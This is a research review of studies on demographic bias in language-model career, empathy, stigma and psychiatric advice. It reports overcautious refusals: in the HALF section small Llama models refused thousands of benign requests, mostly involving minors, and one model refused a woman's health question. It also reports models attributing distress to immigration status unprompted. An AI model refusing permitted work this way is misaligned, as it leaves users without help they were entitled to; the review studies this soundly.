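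The marking result shows that bias can be lenient as well as harsh. When a model accepts a woman's wrong answer, she misses the correction, and warm comments on an essay can have the same effect.

Studies of how much information models give have also found little overall bias. Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Do LLMs Have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?*, collected 434 real questions about jobs, education, investment and health from internet forums. They made a male and a female version of each, and measured the variety of words in the answers with Shannon entropy:

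H = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

p(x) is the share of the answer's words that are the word x. Entropy is low when an answer keeps repeating a few words and high when it uses many different words about equally often. The researchers also used two other measures of vocabulary. They compared answers to men and women for each model, topic and measure, and only one of the 48 comparisons was significant, which is no more than chance would produce.

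But entropy can't detect assumed goals. A list of eight well-paid jobs and a list of eight badly paid ones can have the same score. When the researchers read the answers, they found examples of Llama 3 suggesting jobs with lower median salaries to women, and of financial advice that emphasized flexibility and security more for women. One answer assumed that a single mother was going through a hard time, while the answer to a single father did not. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common the problem is.

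Prabhune and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge which answer in each pair contained more information. It chose the man's answer more often in 14 of 16 combinations of model and topic. For job questions answered by Llama 3, it chose the man's answer 71% of the time and the woman's 26%. However, the published procedure always showed the judge the man's answer first. Some models favour whichever option comes first, so part of this result may be due to answer order rather than gender. Repeating the test with the order reversed would show whether it is.

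The instructions that a company gives a model can matter more than the model's default behavior. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) examined career essays that a model wrote about men and women. With neutral instructions, the model gave stereotypically male jobs to 67.5% of the men and the same share of the women. With deliberately biased instructions, it gave stereotypically female jobs to 93.5% of the women and stereotypically male jobs to none of them. Few companies would write such instructions on purpose, but the experiment shows that a product could add a bias that its underlying model did not display on the same task.

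### Race, age, disability and fitness

There is much less evidence on career advice for groups other than women. Born and colleagues used only names that suggest a White client. In the Denver test, Sorokovikova and colleagues found that models often suggested lower salaries for Hispanic people and people of colour than for White people, and lower salaries for refugees than for expatriates. They then built one profile from the descriptions with the highest average salaries and another from those with the lowest. In 35 of 40 comparisons, the models suggested significantly higher salaries for the first, a male Asian expatriate, than for the second, a female Hispanic refugee. They chose this pair because it was extreme, so most clients would see smaller gaps. Few people would give all these details in a single message, but a chatbot that remembers past conversations could gradually collect them.

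Kearney and colleagues found that both models they tested recommended lower starting salaries to non-White users than to White users, and lower ones to older users for the same job and qualifications. The salary differences by ethnicity were at most a few hundred dollars. Most of the Black people in their data were from Africa, so the results for Black users may partly reflect where they lived or how people there write English.

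No published audit appears to have tested whether AI career coaches give different advice to disabled clients. The nearest evidence is a recruitment study, cited by Keita and colleagues, in which GPT-4 ranked a résumé lower when it included awards related to disability. An AI coach might make a similar error by steering a disabled client towards undemanding jobs, or by focusing on workplace adjustments when the client had asked about pay.

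AI fitness coaches could also assume users' goals. A coach might give a woman a weight-loss plan when she asked about getting stronger, or give a 65-year-old gentle stretches without asking what exercise he already does. Researchers have barely looked for this. *SherpaAI* (2026) notes that most studies of adaptive fitness coaching did not consider gender in their analyses. *Personalized health coaching via coachable health age and counterfactual wearable trajectories* (2026) breaks down its results by health profile, which can show whether a coach works for people with several health risks but not whether it treats men and women with the same risks differently. One criterion in *MoveBench* (2026), a test for AI sports coaches, rewards plans that allow for relevant physical differences between the sexes, but a model could meet it and still assume that women want to be thin.

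The closest thing to an audit is a study by Prabhune and colleagues, who collected 89 health questions, some about diet and exercise. They asked each version of every question 50 times and compared the vocabulary of the answers. For GPT-4 Turbo, the answers to men and women differed significantly on 1% to 6% of the questions, depending on the measure, which is about what chance would produce. For a small Llama 3 model, the figure was 30% to 38%. In one case, that model gave the man a long, detailed answer and refused to answer the woman.

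## Empathy and support for different users in distress

When someone tells a chatbot about loneliness, panic or thoughts of suicide, the tone of the reply can matter as much as the advice. A good reply shows concern, reflects the person's situation accurately and points to urgent help if there is danger. A model could do any of these worse for some groups than for others, and a person in distress is unlikely to notice.

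### GPT-4 and the people on support forums

*Can AI Relate* (Gabriel, Puri and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence of such a gap. The study collected 12,513 posts from 26 mental-health communities on Reddit, along with about 70,000 replies from other users, and used GPT-4 to write replies to some of the posts.

They first compared the overall quality of the replies. Two licensed clinical psychologists rated replies to 50 posts without knowing whether GPT-4 or a Reddit user had written each one. The psychologists scored three parts of empathy from 0 (absent) to 2 (strong): warmth or concern (emotional reaction), an understanding of the person's experience (interpretation), and an attempt to find out more about it (exploration). They also scored, from 1 to 5, how well the reply encouraged the person's own reasons for change. The table gives each psychologist's average scores.

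| Measure | Reddit users | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reaction | 0.23 and 0.50 | 0.86 and 1.11 |
| Interpretation | 0.91 and 0.91 | 0.75 and 0.93 |
| Exploration | 0.27 and 0.05 | 0.43 and 0.43 |
| Encouraging change | 2.08 and 2.31 | 3.08 and 3.13 |

GPT-4 did better on everything except interpretation. The paper's headline figure, that GPT-4 was 48% better at encouraging change, matches the first psychologist's scores, but the second's give about 35%.

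These ratings show nothing about race, because the researchers had removed demographic details from the posts. To study race, they had GPT-4 guess each writer's race from the post and used automatic classifiers to score the empathy of the replies. Of the posts they analysed, GPT-4 guessed that 253 were by Black writers, 58 by Asian writers and 47 by White writers, and it made no guess for the other 520.

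GPT-4's replies to Black writers scored 2% to 15% lower on empathy than its replies to White writers or those of unknown race, depending on the instructions and the comparison group. For Asian writers, the gap was 5% to 17%. The paper's abstract gives 2% to 13% for Black writers because it compares them only with writers of unknown race. Empathy did not differ significantly by age or gender. Reddit users' replies had a similar racial gap, with average empathy scores of 0.447 for Black writers, 0.439 for Asian writers and 0.503 for White writers.

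### The same post from a different writer

Posts by Black and White writers may differ in many ways, so Gabriel and colleagues also ran a counterfactual audit. They took 11 posts that gave GPT-4 no clue to the writer's identity and added either an explicit statement, such as "I am a 32yo Black woman", or a hint, such as a mention of natural hair. They had GPT-4 reply to every version and asked online workers to do the same, writing as if to a friend. These are the scores for emotional reaction, averaged over men and women and over both kinds of cue.

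| Who replied | Black writer | White writer | No cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4 | 1.34 | 1.36 | 1.39 |

The workers' replies were about 21% less warm to Black writers than to White ones. For GPT-4, the difference was between 1% and 2%. Eleven posts are too few to rule out a small bias, but this test gives little evidence that GPT-4 replied less warmly when a writer was identified as Black.

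The larger gap in the real posts may therefore come partly from their subject matter. Some of the posts came from three communities for Black people, and some of those may not have been about distress at all. One example the researchers used to show GPT-4 how to infer race was a post joking about growing out braids, and a sensible reply to a joke contains less sympathy than a reply to someone in despair.

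Other studies suggest that the topic matters a great deal. In *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation*, Star, Aquilina and Lin (2026) fed two small models posts from five Reddit communities, including ones for mothers, fathers and non-binary people, a piece at a time. The kind of support differed between communities, but the differences followed topics and habits of discussion rather than demographic categories. In *The Biased Oracle* (2025), Claude and a GPT model explained diagnoses to invented patients. Neither showed a significant gap in empathy by gender, but the diagnosis made a large difference, and both showed the least empathy for heart disease. However, each model rated its own answers, so a bias in the answers could also have affected the ratings.

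Dialect is another possible cause. Real posts contain a person's own way of writing, which the edited posts did not. Tonneau and colleagues found that dialect can change a model's answers even when the model does not infer the user's race. Gabriel's team did not separate the effects of topic and dialect, so the cause of the original gap remains unknown.

### How the instructions changed the gap

Gabriel and colleagues gave GPT-4 five different sets of instructions. The first three were to reply in the style of a social media post, a mental-health forum or a clinician. The fourth was not to use the writer's race, gender or age, and the fifth was to use them.

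When GPT-4 was told to ignore demographics, its replies to Black writers still scored significantly lower on emotional reaction than its replies to White writers. Its replies showed no significant racial differences only when it was told to use demographics. That instruction is not a general remedy, because GPT-3.5 still had gaps when given it. The sample also had only 47 White writers and 58 Asian writers, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that a gap has gone.

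Instructing a model to use someone's race could raise its empathy scores for a bad reason. The model might attribute the person's troubles to their race, and the classifiers might score this as understanding.

### Empathy scores in newer models

In *TRUSTMH-BENCH*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models, six general-purpose and six specialised for medicine or mental health. They took emotional-support conversations, removed anything that suggested who the person was, and then varied the person's race, gender, age, religion or income, which gave 15 groups. GPT-4.1 scored each reply from 0 to 5 for fluency, professionalism, empathy and helpfulness. They measured unfairness as the highest group average minus the lowest.

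| Model | Average support score | Range by race | Range across all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 4.95 | 0.035 | 0.060 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| GPT-4o mini | 4.28 | 0.017 | 0.140 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.18 | 0.075 | 0.180 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.63 | 0.060 | 0.220 |
| Meditron3-70B (medical) | 3.55 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| PsycoLLM (mental health) | 3.23 | 0.178 | 0.289 |

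The range across racial groups was less than 2% of the average score for the general-purpose models, but about 7% for the specialised model Meditron3-70B. Five of the six specialised models had a larger overall range than any general-purpose model, so training a model for health care does not ensure that it treats people evenly.

Even a perfectly fair model would have a range above zero by chance, and the published figures have no margins of error, so it is unclear how much of each range is due to chance. GPT-5.1 also scored so close to the maximum that its scores had little room to differ, and a stricter judge might have found larger gaps. Xiong and colleagues describe the worst models' ranges as seven to eight times GPT-5.1's, but this compares those models' overall ranges with GPT-5.1's ranges for single characteristics. When overall ranges are used for both, the ratio is between four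 and five. The results also don't show which groups got the worse replies.

Culture may matter more than race in some models. *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* (Malik, Karnaze and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 300 real accounts of emotional experiences, each paired with an invented description of the writer's age, gender and culture. It reports that all four showed the least empathy towards people from Confucian cultures. But its summary figures for Llama 3 appear to show warmer emotional reactions to this group than to writers with no description, so the finding is hard to interpret.

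### Equal safety, different explanations

*CompAIssionate Other* (Goel, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent test of what happens when a person in distress states an identity. The researchers used 1,307 social media posts, most of which expressed suicidal thoughts or described self-harm. They either added a sentence such as "I'm Black", "I'm an immigrant", "I'm White" or "I'm a teacher" to the start of each post or left the post unchanged. Six models replied, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and several small open models.

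Each model recognised suicide risk and gave a crisis contact at almost the same rates for marginalised and majority identities, with differences of less than two percentage points. The choice of model mattered far more. Phi-4-mini recognised the risk in about half of its replies, and Gemini did so in at least 96%.

The models' explanations of distress did vary with the writer's stated identity. Goel and colleagues counted how often a reply blamed the distress on that identity when the post had not. In the two sets of high-risk posts, Gemini did this in 4.6% and 8.7% of replies to marginalised writers, compared with 0.5% and 0.3% for majority writers. The rates for immigrants were 14% and 34%. In the reply to one post that mentioned worries about rent, a sentence referred to "financial worries" when the writer was White but to "your immigration status" when the writer was an immigrant.

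The models' replies attributed distress to identity more often for immigrants than for any other group, yet fewer than 3% of replies to immigrants included a resource meant for them. For gay, lesbian, bisexual and trans writers, 15% to 28% of replies included a specialist resource.

A language model did the counting, but a researcher who checked 50 of its labels agreed with 49. It is harder to say how often these explanations do harm. Immigration status can cause distress, and some people would be glad that the chatbot had raised it. But the chatbot stated a guess as if the person had said it. It could avoid this by asking whether immigration was part of the problem.

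### When a model refuses to answer

Some users may get no help at all. *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on tasks from nine fields. One task was to classify short messages about everyday stress. After the researchers added demographic details, Llama 3.2 3B refused more than 6,200 requests and Llama 3.1 8B refused more than 9,900.

The refusals affected young people most. On a scale from 0 to 100 combining different kinds of accuracy, both Llama models scored about 60 without demographic detail and about 25 when the text described the writer as a minor. For adults, the models' scores fell by only 2 and 6 points. Their scores also fell further for Arab writers (14 and 17 points) than for Western ones (7 and 11). None of the four commercial models lost more than about 2 points for any group.

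Mekky and colleagues blame overcautious safety training rather than prejudice. That seems right for minors, because the 3B model also refused more than 2,200 requests for film recommendations, 99.4% of which involved minors. Either cause would leave a 15-year-old without a reply. However, classifying a message is a different task from comforting its writer, so these models might still answer a teenager in an ordinary conversation. In Goel's study, which also tested Llama 3.1 8B, stating a marginalised identity did not make that model refuse more often, but the study didn't vary age.

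### What practitioners noticed

Automatic tests can find only the faults that researchers thought to count. Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*, asked practitioners to look for faults. Over 18 months, seven trained peer counsellors played the client in 110 sessions with chatbots. The chatbots were GPT, Llama and Claude models instructed to follow cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people examine and change unhelpful thoughts. Three licensed psychologists then reviewed 27 further sessions, in which a model replied to clients' messages from real counselling transcripts.

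The practitioners identified 15 kinds of ethical violation, three of which concerned discrimination. A counsellor found that the system flagged accounts of abuse by women as violations of its terms, but not similar accounts of abuse by men. In another session, a client's description of shame over a ritual from a minority religion triggered a warning about extremism. In a third case, a client from the Global South felt torn between looking after herself and her duty to her family, and the chatbot steered her towards independence and personal boundaries.

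Iftikhar and colleagues did not measure how often these things happened or send the same messages from clients of different backgrounds. Some of the warnings may have come from the company's moderation software rather than the model. The models are also old; the newest is from 2024. The cases are still useful because they show faults that a score for warmth would miss. In one reviewed session, a client was sad because breaking her family's rules had hurt her mother. The chatbot assured her that other people's actions did not define her worth, which was kind but had little to do with what was troubling her.

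### Whether empathy scores measure good support

The scoring guide that Gabriel and colleagues used gives top marks for interpretation to a reply that names a feeling the person has not stated, or that describes a similar experience of the helper's own. A chatbot has never had a panic attack, for example, so it could describe one of its own only by making it up. The psychologists in the Brown University study by Iftikhar and colleagues objected even to phrases like "I understand", which they called deceptive empathy. Giving top marks for naming unstated feelings could also reward the unsupported explanations that Goel and colleagues found. They suggest that such guesses may account for some of the apparent improvement in empathy towards marginalised users, though they did not test this.

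Automatic scores may also miss much of what clinicians see. The psychologists gave GPT-4's replies 0.75 and 0.93 for interpretation. In the test with edited posts, the classifiers' overall averages imply interpretation scores of only about 0.1. The posts and reply lengths differed between the tests, but the discrepancy is still large. With interpretation scores this low, the classifiers' overall empathy score for GPT-4 mostly measured warm language, so the racial gap may have been mainly in warmth.

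People find empathy hard to judge too. In the study by Star and colleagues, two people labelled the same replies for validation (treating the person's view as reasonable), and they agreed only slightly more than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.16. People judge more reliably whether a reply contains advice, and recording the kinds of support given can reveal differences that a single score would miss. For example, the models in that study explained less as their internal signals of the user's distress rose. If a model overestimated the distress of one group, people in that group might get sympathy when they needed information.

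A model can also be more empathetic than helpful. In the tests by Xiong and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 4.58 for empathy but only 3.27 for helpfulness. *Assessing the Quality of Mental Health Support in LLM Responses* (2026), in which two psychiatrically trained experts assessed nine models, likewise found a gap between the models' practical guidance and their emotional support. An audit should therefore report warmth, accuracy, useful advice and safety separately for each group. Those results still wouldn't show whether people feel better afterwards, which Gabriel's team consider the better measure.

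### Whether the 2024 gap persists

Recent general-purpose models seem to give about equally warm and safe replies whatever race a person states. This may not be much of an improvement, because GPT-4 already treated writers of the edited posts almost equally. Young and Matthews find a clearer change in pain management, where older models showed racial gaps and recent ones mostly do not, and they attribute it to post-training. But the older and newer studies used different tests, so some of that change may come from the methods.

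The larger gap in 2024 appeared in replies to real posts, where the only signs of race were what people wrote and how they wrote it. Nobody appears to have repeated that test on current models. The gap may have shrunk along with other racial gaps, or it may never have been a response to race. Running current models on the original posts and comparing their replies to writers who describe similar troubles would help distinguish these possibilities.

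## Stigma, diagnosis and treatment advice

A chatbot can be biased about an illness as well as about a group of people. Stigma about schizophrenia could affect the reply to anyone who mentions hearing voices, whatever that person's race or sex. Race or sex could also change the diagnosis or treatment a model suggests for the same symptoms.

### Attitudes to people with mental illness

*Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known test of stigma in language models. The test uses descriptions of fictitious people from the National Stigma Studies, which measure American attitudes to mental illness. Each description fits depression, schizophrenia, alcohol dependence or ordinary troubles, but none names a condition. The man with schizophrenia believes that people are spying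 on him, has stopped bathing regularly and hears voices. The man with alcohol dependence needs to drink twice as much as he used to, can't cut down and cancels plans he made the day before.

The researchers varied each person's sex, race and education, which gave 72 descriptions. They asked five models how willing they would be to have the person as a friend, neighbour, colleague, companion for an evening or relative by marriage, and how likely the person was to be violent towards others. An unwilling answer or a prediction of violence counted as stigma. The instructions summarised good therapeutic practice, including a rule against stigmatising clients, to give the models the best chance of avoiding stigma.

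GPT-4o gave stigmatising answers 38% of the time, rising to 43% for alcohol dependence. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the figures were 75% and 79%. Four of the five models showed significantly more stigma towards schizophrenia and alcohol dependence than towards depression, and none showed any towards ordinary troubles. Every model always answered against letting the person with alcohol dependence marry into the family. The largest Llama model almost always predicted that the person with schizophrenia would be violent, although the description mentions no threats or violence.

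Larger models did not consistently show less stigma. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters showed more stigma than the 70-billion version but less than the 8-billion one. GPT-4o did not differ significantly from the much older Llama 2. This comparison is weak evidence about newer models in general, because Llama 2 was the only old model in the test and all five models are old now.

The order of the conditions resembles public opinion. In *Stigmatising Attitudes Towards People With Depression, Bipolar Disorder, Borderline Personality, ADHD*, a survey of about 5,900 Australian adults, respondents wanted more distance from someone with long-term schizophrenia than from someone with depression, and saw the person with schizophrenia as more dangerous. Similar attitudes appear in the kind of text models learn from. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) checks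 news articles and Reddit posts for passages that portray people with mental illness as dangerous, unpredictable, incompetent or pitiable. Training text is therefore a likely source of the models' answers, though nobody has traced them to it.

Some of the unwilling answers are easier to defend than others. According to the description, the man with alcohol dependence has become unreliable, so a reluctant answer about depending on him at work has a factual basis. A factual basis for refusing him as a neighbour is much harder to find.

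### Newer models and their reasoning

In *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma* (2026), Sankar, Nafar and colleagues at BetterHelp, an online therapy company, repeated the test on eight newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5. They added descriptions of bipolar disorder, borderline personality disorder, eating disorders and psychosis, and had the models write out their reasoning before answering. Two clinical psychologists sorted stigmatising statements into categories and rated their severity from 1 (none) to 5 (overt). The researchers then used Claude Opus 4.5 to apply this scheme to all the reasoning.

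On Moore's measure, the more capable Claude models gave fewer stigmatising final answers, but their reasoning did not improve to match. For example, the reason one model gave for accepting a depressed woman marrying into the family was that her illness "is treatable", which implies that an untreatable illness would be a reason to reject her.

Sankar and colleagues conclude that looking only at models' final answers misses a good deal of stigma in their reasoning. They are probably right, but their method may exaggerate the amount. They counted even reasoning with a severity of 2, which means low stigma, although for most models the gap between reasoning and answers remained at a stricter threshold. They also penalised some accurate observations. The man in the eating disorder description weighs himself most mornings, avoids restaurants and worries about losing control if he eats one "cheat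 meal". A model's statement that he "shows signs of an eating disorder" scored 3 for treating normal behaviour as illness, even though the researchers wrote the description to portray an eating disorder. This makes the high counts for that condition hard to interpret.

The result for ordinary troubles is more convincing because that description contains no illness to recognise. Most models' reasoning still treated occasional worry and poor sleep as symptoms, and did so more when the model was instructed to act as an expert therapist, as it is in many mental-health products. Claude Opus 4.5 received only 18 stigma labels for this description, against 40 to 58 for the other models in the main comparison, but it was also the judge and may have been lenient with its own reasoning.

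### Whether attitudes predict treatment

Moore and colleagues warn that a model's survey answers may not match how it behaves in other situations. Some of the survey questions, such as whether a person may marry into the family, concern decisions a chatbot never makes. They also tested replies to people with delusions, suicidal thoughts and other serious symptoms, and no model responded appropriately as often as human therapists did. However, that experiment did not link a model's mistakes to its survey answers.

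Xu and Hu (2026) partly test the link in *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-4o and Qwen3 standard stigma questionnaires in English and Chinese, and both models showed more stigma in Chinese on most of them. They then asked the models to identify stigmatising remarks in conversations about a person with mental-health difficulties. Both models also did worse at this in Chinese. GPT-4o identified 46.6% of the remarks in English and 42.8% in Chinese, and Qwen3 identified 54.7% and 44.1%.

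However, GPT-4o had the larger rise on five of the seven questionnaire scores but the smaller drop in detection. Only two models and two languages were tested, and the Chinese conversations were machine-translated, so something other than stigma could account for both changes.

Advice on ordinary troubles suggests a weaker link. Flathers and colleagues gave 41 models a set of cases that included a person under everyday stress. When asked for recommendations, the models named an average of 1.6 treatments or resources for this person, compared with 11.8 across all cases. When 29 of the models rated lists of options, they put "no treatment" first or joint first 93% of the time. Sankar and colleagues found a tendency in models' reasoning to see illness in ordinary worry, but this evidently need not lead to overtreatment. However, Flathers and colleagues did not tell their models to act as therapists,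 and doing so might have changed the results.

*Please Reach Out* (Rosellini and Mueller, 2026) tested models more directly, by writing to them as a person with symptoms. It used 840 messages covering 42 symptoms of depression and anxiety. All eight models referred users to professional help much more often once users disclosed a mild symptom, but responses to more severe symptoms varied greatly between models. The type of symptom also affected whether a model suggested a mental-health professional, a general healthcare professional or a helpline. Some of this variation is sensible, since a doctor may need to rule out a physical cause of fatigue. The study did not cover schizophrenia or alcohol dependence, for which the survey answers were worst.

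For schizophrenia, the closest evidence is about job recommendations. Lange, Koutsouleris and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Job Recommendations for People With Schizophrenia Spectrum Disorder*, gave Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 the hospital discharge summaries of 450 real patients and asked three times per patient for a suitable job. Gemini suggested data entry clerk 37% of the time and library assistant 18% of the time. Nearly half of Claude's suggestions were library jobs. The models' explanations focused on avoiding stress and social contact and rarely mentioned a patient's interests or ambitions. Yet in trials of supported employment, which helps people with severe mental illness into ordinary jobs at every level, about 50% to 65% of participants found such work, compared with 15% to 25% of those who received standard services.

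The lack of variety in Gemini's job suggestions is not specific to schizophrenia. Its suggestions for 50 patients with no psychiatric diagnosis were even more concentrated, with medical secretary making up 47% of them. The kind of work did differ in a way that looks like stigma, since janitorial assistant and document-shredding assistant were among the ten most common suggestions only for the patients with schizophrenia. But 64% of the comparison group were women, compared with 31% of the patients with schizophrenia, so a stereotype about women and secretarial work may explain part of the difference. Running the same summaries with the psychiatric diagnosis removed would be a better test, although that would also mean removing much of a psychiatric discharge summary.

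People may reveal more to a chatbot than to a person, but *Disclosure is not destigmatization* warns that a chatbot that is easy to confide in can still reinforce harmful assumptions. For now, a model's survey answers justify examining its advice to people with schizophrenia or alcohol dependence, but they are a poor substitute for examining the advice itself.

### Race, diagnosis and treatment

Psychiatrists have long diagnosed Black and White patients differently. In *Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment*, Bouguettaya, Stuart and Aboujaoude (2025) tested whether language models do the same. They gave ten cases, covering five diagnoses, to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and NewMes-15, a version of Llama 3 specialised for medicine. Each case had three versions. One left out the patient's race, one implied that the patient was African American, and one stated it. A clinical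 psychologist and a social psychologist scored the 120 answers for bias.

The models often proposed worse treatment when the case stated or implied the patient's race, but their diagnoses changed little. NewMes-15 showed the most bias and Gemini the least. Lutton reports in *Schizophrenia Diagnoses Have Highest Likelihood of AI Racial Bias, Study Shows* that the bias was greatest in the schizophrenia cases.

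The study is too small to support much more than a suspicion. It collected 120 answers from four models on three versions of ten cases, so each model answered each version only once, and some of the differences may be ordinary variation between answers. Treatment plans also have many more details that can vary than diagnoses do. No version said that the patient was White, so the study can't separate the effect of being Black from the effect of mentioning race at all. Two people scored the answers using their own judgement, and they probably knew which version was which because they compared the versions with one another.

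The diagnoses may have been stable only because the cases were clear. For *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,152 case descriptions and submitted them to ten models. Half described unmistakable anorexia, and the other half used vaguer wording, such as "a noticeable amount of weight" instead of "over 15 percent of body weight". Within each set of matched cases, the only difference was an opening statement of the patient's sex, race, age, income, level of English and the type of area they lived in.

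The models diagnosed anorexia almost every time in the clear cases, whoever the patient was, but only 24% of the time in the vague ones. In the vague cases, the odds of a diagnosis of major depression were 6.1 times as high for Black patients, and 9.6 times as high for Latino patients, as for White patients.

Those figures are odds ratios, which sound larger than the change in probability they describe. Suppose a White patient has a 40% chance of a depression diagnosis, which is odds of 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. Multiplying those odds by 6.1 gives 4.1, which is a probability of 4.1/5.1, or 80%. The Black patient would be twice as likely to get the diagnosis, which is a very large effect for one word in the description but much smaller than the sixfold difference reported in the study's abstract.

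Clinicians have often pictured anorexia as an illness of affluent White girls, and the results for Black and Latino patients fit that picture. But contrary to it, the models diagnosed anorexia more readily in Asian patients than in White ones, and less readily in women than in men. Anorexia may not have been the right answer, because the vague cases included recent stress and social withdrawal, which could point to depression. Even so, the diagnosis shouldn't depend on the patient's race. Real patients rarely describe themselves in textbook terms, so the vague cases are probably the better guide to practice.

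### Who is asking

Treatment advice can also depend on who is asking. Flathers and colleagues wrote 19 cases in three versions: a clinician's notes, a relative's account and the patient's own message. Each version came with five questions, one open ("What would you recommend for me?") and four about particular kinds of treatment. They sent each of the 285 prompts three times to each of 41 models and collected 35,055 responses.

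The models recommended consulting a professional in 95% of responses to relatives and patients and 66% of responses to clinicians, which is reasonable. Their advice on binge-eating disorder is more troubling. The table shows how often they recommended lisdexamfetamine, the only drug the FDA has approved for the condition.

| Who asks | Open question | Question about medication |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 92% | 91% |
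| Relative | 36% | 83% |
| Patient | 18% | 79% |

A patient who knows to ask about medication will usually hear of the drug. One who asks what might help usually won't.

The clinician's version always named the diagnosis, while the patient's version named it for only 7 of the 17 conditions and also had spelling mistakes and missing apostrophes. Any of these differences could affect the advice. But the models recommended the drug to most patients who asked about medication, so the patient's own words were usually enough for the models to identify it as a possible treatment.

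Not mentioning lisdexamfetamine can be justified, because it is a stimulant that can be dangerous for people with anorexia, bulimia or bipolar disorder, and a patient's account may not rule those out. However, when the models did mention the drug to patients or relatives, they usually also referred them to a prescriber, so they could inform people without encouraging them to treat themselves. The omission matters most to people who have no clinician to ask.

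### Separating what is common from what a model endorses

A model may name a treatment because its training text mentions it often, or omit one because the text rarely mentions it. To separate this effect from the model's assessment of the treatment, Flathers and colleagues also gave 29 models complete lists of options, including 139 medications and 69 talking therapies. The models rated every option, however obscure, as a first choice for the same patient, from −3 (harmful) to +3 (excellent).

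When a model often names a treatment that it rates poorly, familiarity may be the reason. Rarely naming a treatment is not a sign of disapproval if the model rates it well. For example, twenty of the models never recommended lisdexamfetamine to a patient who asked the open question, yet they rated it +2.2 on average for that patient, slightly above the +2.0 they gave it when a clinician was asking.

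The models generally named treatments that they also rated well. Of the 239 treatments that appeared in at least 5% of answers to the open question, only eight had an average rating below zero. Two of these were antipsychotics for obsessive-compulsive disorder, which came up in about a quarter of the answers. This apparent contradiction arose because the rating task asked only about first choices, while nearly every answer that mentioned the antipsychotics presented them as an addition for patients whose first treatment had not worked well enough.

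Comparing a model's ratings with its recommendations has a limit, because both come from the same training. When asked about apps for the person under everyday stress, the models recommended the meditation app Headspace in 84% of responses and gave it an average rating of +2.2. A heavily promoted app could get both results if the training data contains a lot of flattering text about it. The method would still be useful for studying racial bias. If a model rated a therapy equally for Black and White patients but suggested it less often to Black patients, developers would know that the problem was in which treatments the model brings up. Flathers and colleagues list varying the patients' demographics as a next step.

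### Simulated patients and real populations

Researchers can also test what a model associates with a group by having it play members of that group. In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, Keough (2026) had four inexpensive models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, complete psychological questionnaires as people of different races, gender identities, incomes and relationship statuses, and compared 28,800 responses with a large American health survey. The depression questionnaire, the PHQ-8, covers eight symptoms and is scored from 0 to 24, with 10 as the usual threshold for treatment.

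In every group that Keough could check, the simulated people's average depression score was 2.8 to 5.5 points above the real average. Of all the simulated people, 18% reached the treatment threshold, compared with 7.5% of real adults. The gaps between groups were also wrong, but less uniformly.

| Groups compared | Real gap | Simulated gap |
|---|---|---|
| Black minus White | +0.33 | −0.13 |
| Hispanic minus White | +0.24 | −0.03 |
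| Asian minus White | −0.76 | −1.07 |
| Women minus men | +0.94 | +0.84 |
| Low income minus high income | +2.02 | +4.75 |

The models erased the gaps for Black and Hispanic people rather than exaggerating them, although the real gaps are so small that this error would hardly matter to an individual. The models exaggerated the income gap most. Part of this came from the prompts, which said that the low-income people were on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Real people who are both poor and on Medicaid score higher than poor people in general. Comparing the simulated group with them raises the real gap to about 3.3, still well below the simulated gap of 4.75.

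The general excess is also less certain than it looks. The real data are from 2005 to 2018, and using the 2021 to 2023 survey instead reduces the excess by about a point. A prompt that resembles a clinic visit may lead a model to portray the kind of person who visits clinics, and Keough estimates that comparing the results with primary-care patients would remove about half of the excess. He worked alone, and he chose cheap models. Stronger ones may do better.

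A chatbot could pass a test on simulated patients like these without being tested on severe depression. None of the 14,400 simulated people who weren't transgender had a severe score of 20 or more, compared with about one in 170 real adults. A clinician reading the cases one at a time would notice little wrong, because nearly all of the simulated people with high scores had a believable combination of symptoms.

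### Culture and the symptoms of depression

Clinicians have found that people in many East Asian countries more often describe depression through bodily symptoms, such as fatigue or pain, while people in Western countries more often mention sadness or loss of interest. In one comparison, 60% of Malaysian Chinese patients and 13% of White Australian patients first reported bodily symptoms. A model trained mostly on Western text might not reflect this difference.

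Sakai, An and colleagues (2025), in *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?*, asked GPT-4o and four small open models to choose symptoms for a depressed person who was American, Canadian, Australian, Japanese, Chinese or Indian. Five of the 14 symptoms offered were bodily. The researchers subtracted the bodily share of symptoms chosen for Western people from the share for Eastern people, so a positive result would match the clinical pattern.

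With English prompts, the models followed the pattern in only 3 of 30 combinations of model and instructions. When they could choose several symptoms, the two shares usually differed by no more than five percentage points. Prompts in Japanese, Chinese or Hindi moved the result in the expected direction in half of the combinations, but the improvement was statistically significant only for DeepSeek. The models kept choosing fatigue and depressed mood for every nationality.

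As with the clinic figures for ADHD, this pattern is a disputable standard for judging chatbots, because the difference between East and West depends partly on whether researchers use interviews or questionnaires. A chatbot that assumed a Japanese user's depression must show up as physical symptoms would also be stereotyping. The models did at least treat fatigue as a central symptom for everyone, which should help people who describe their distress that way.

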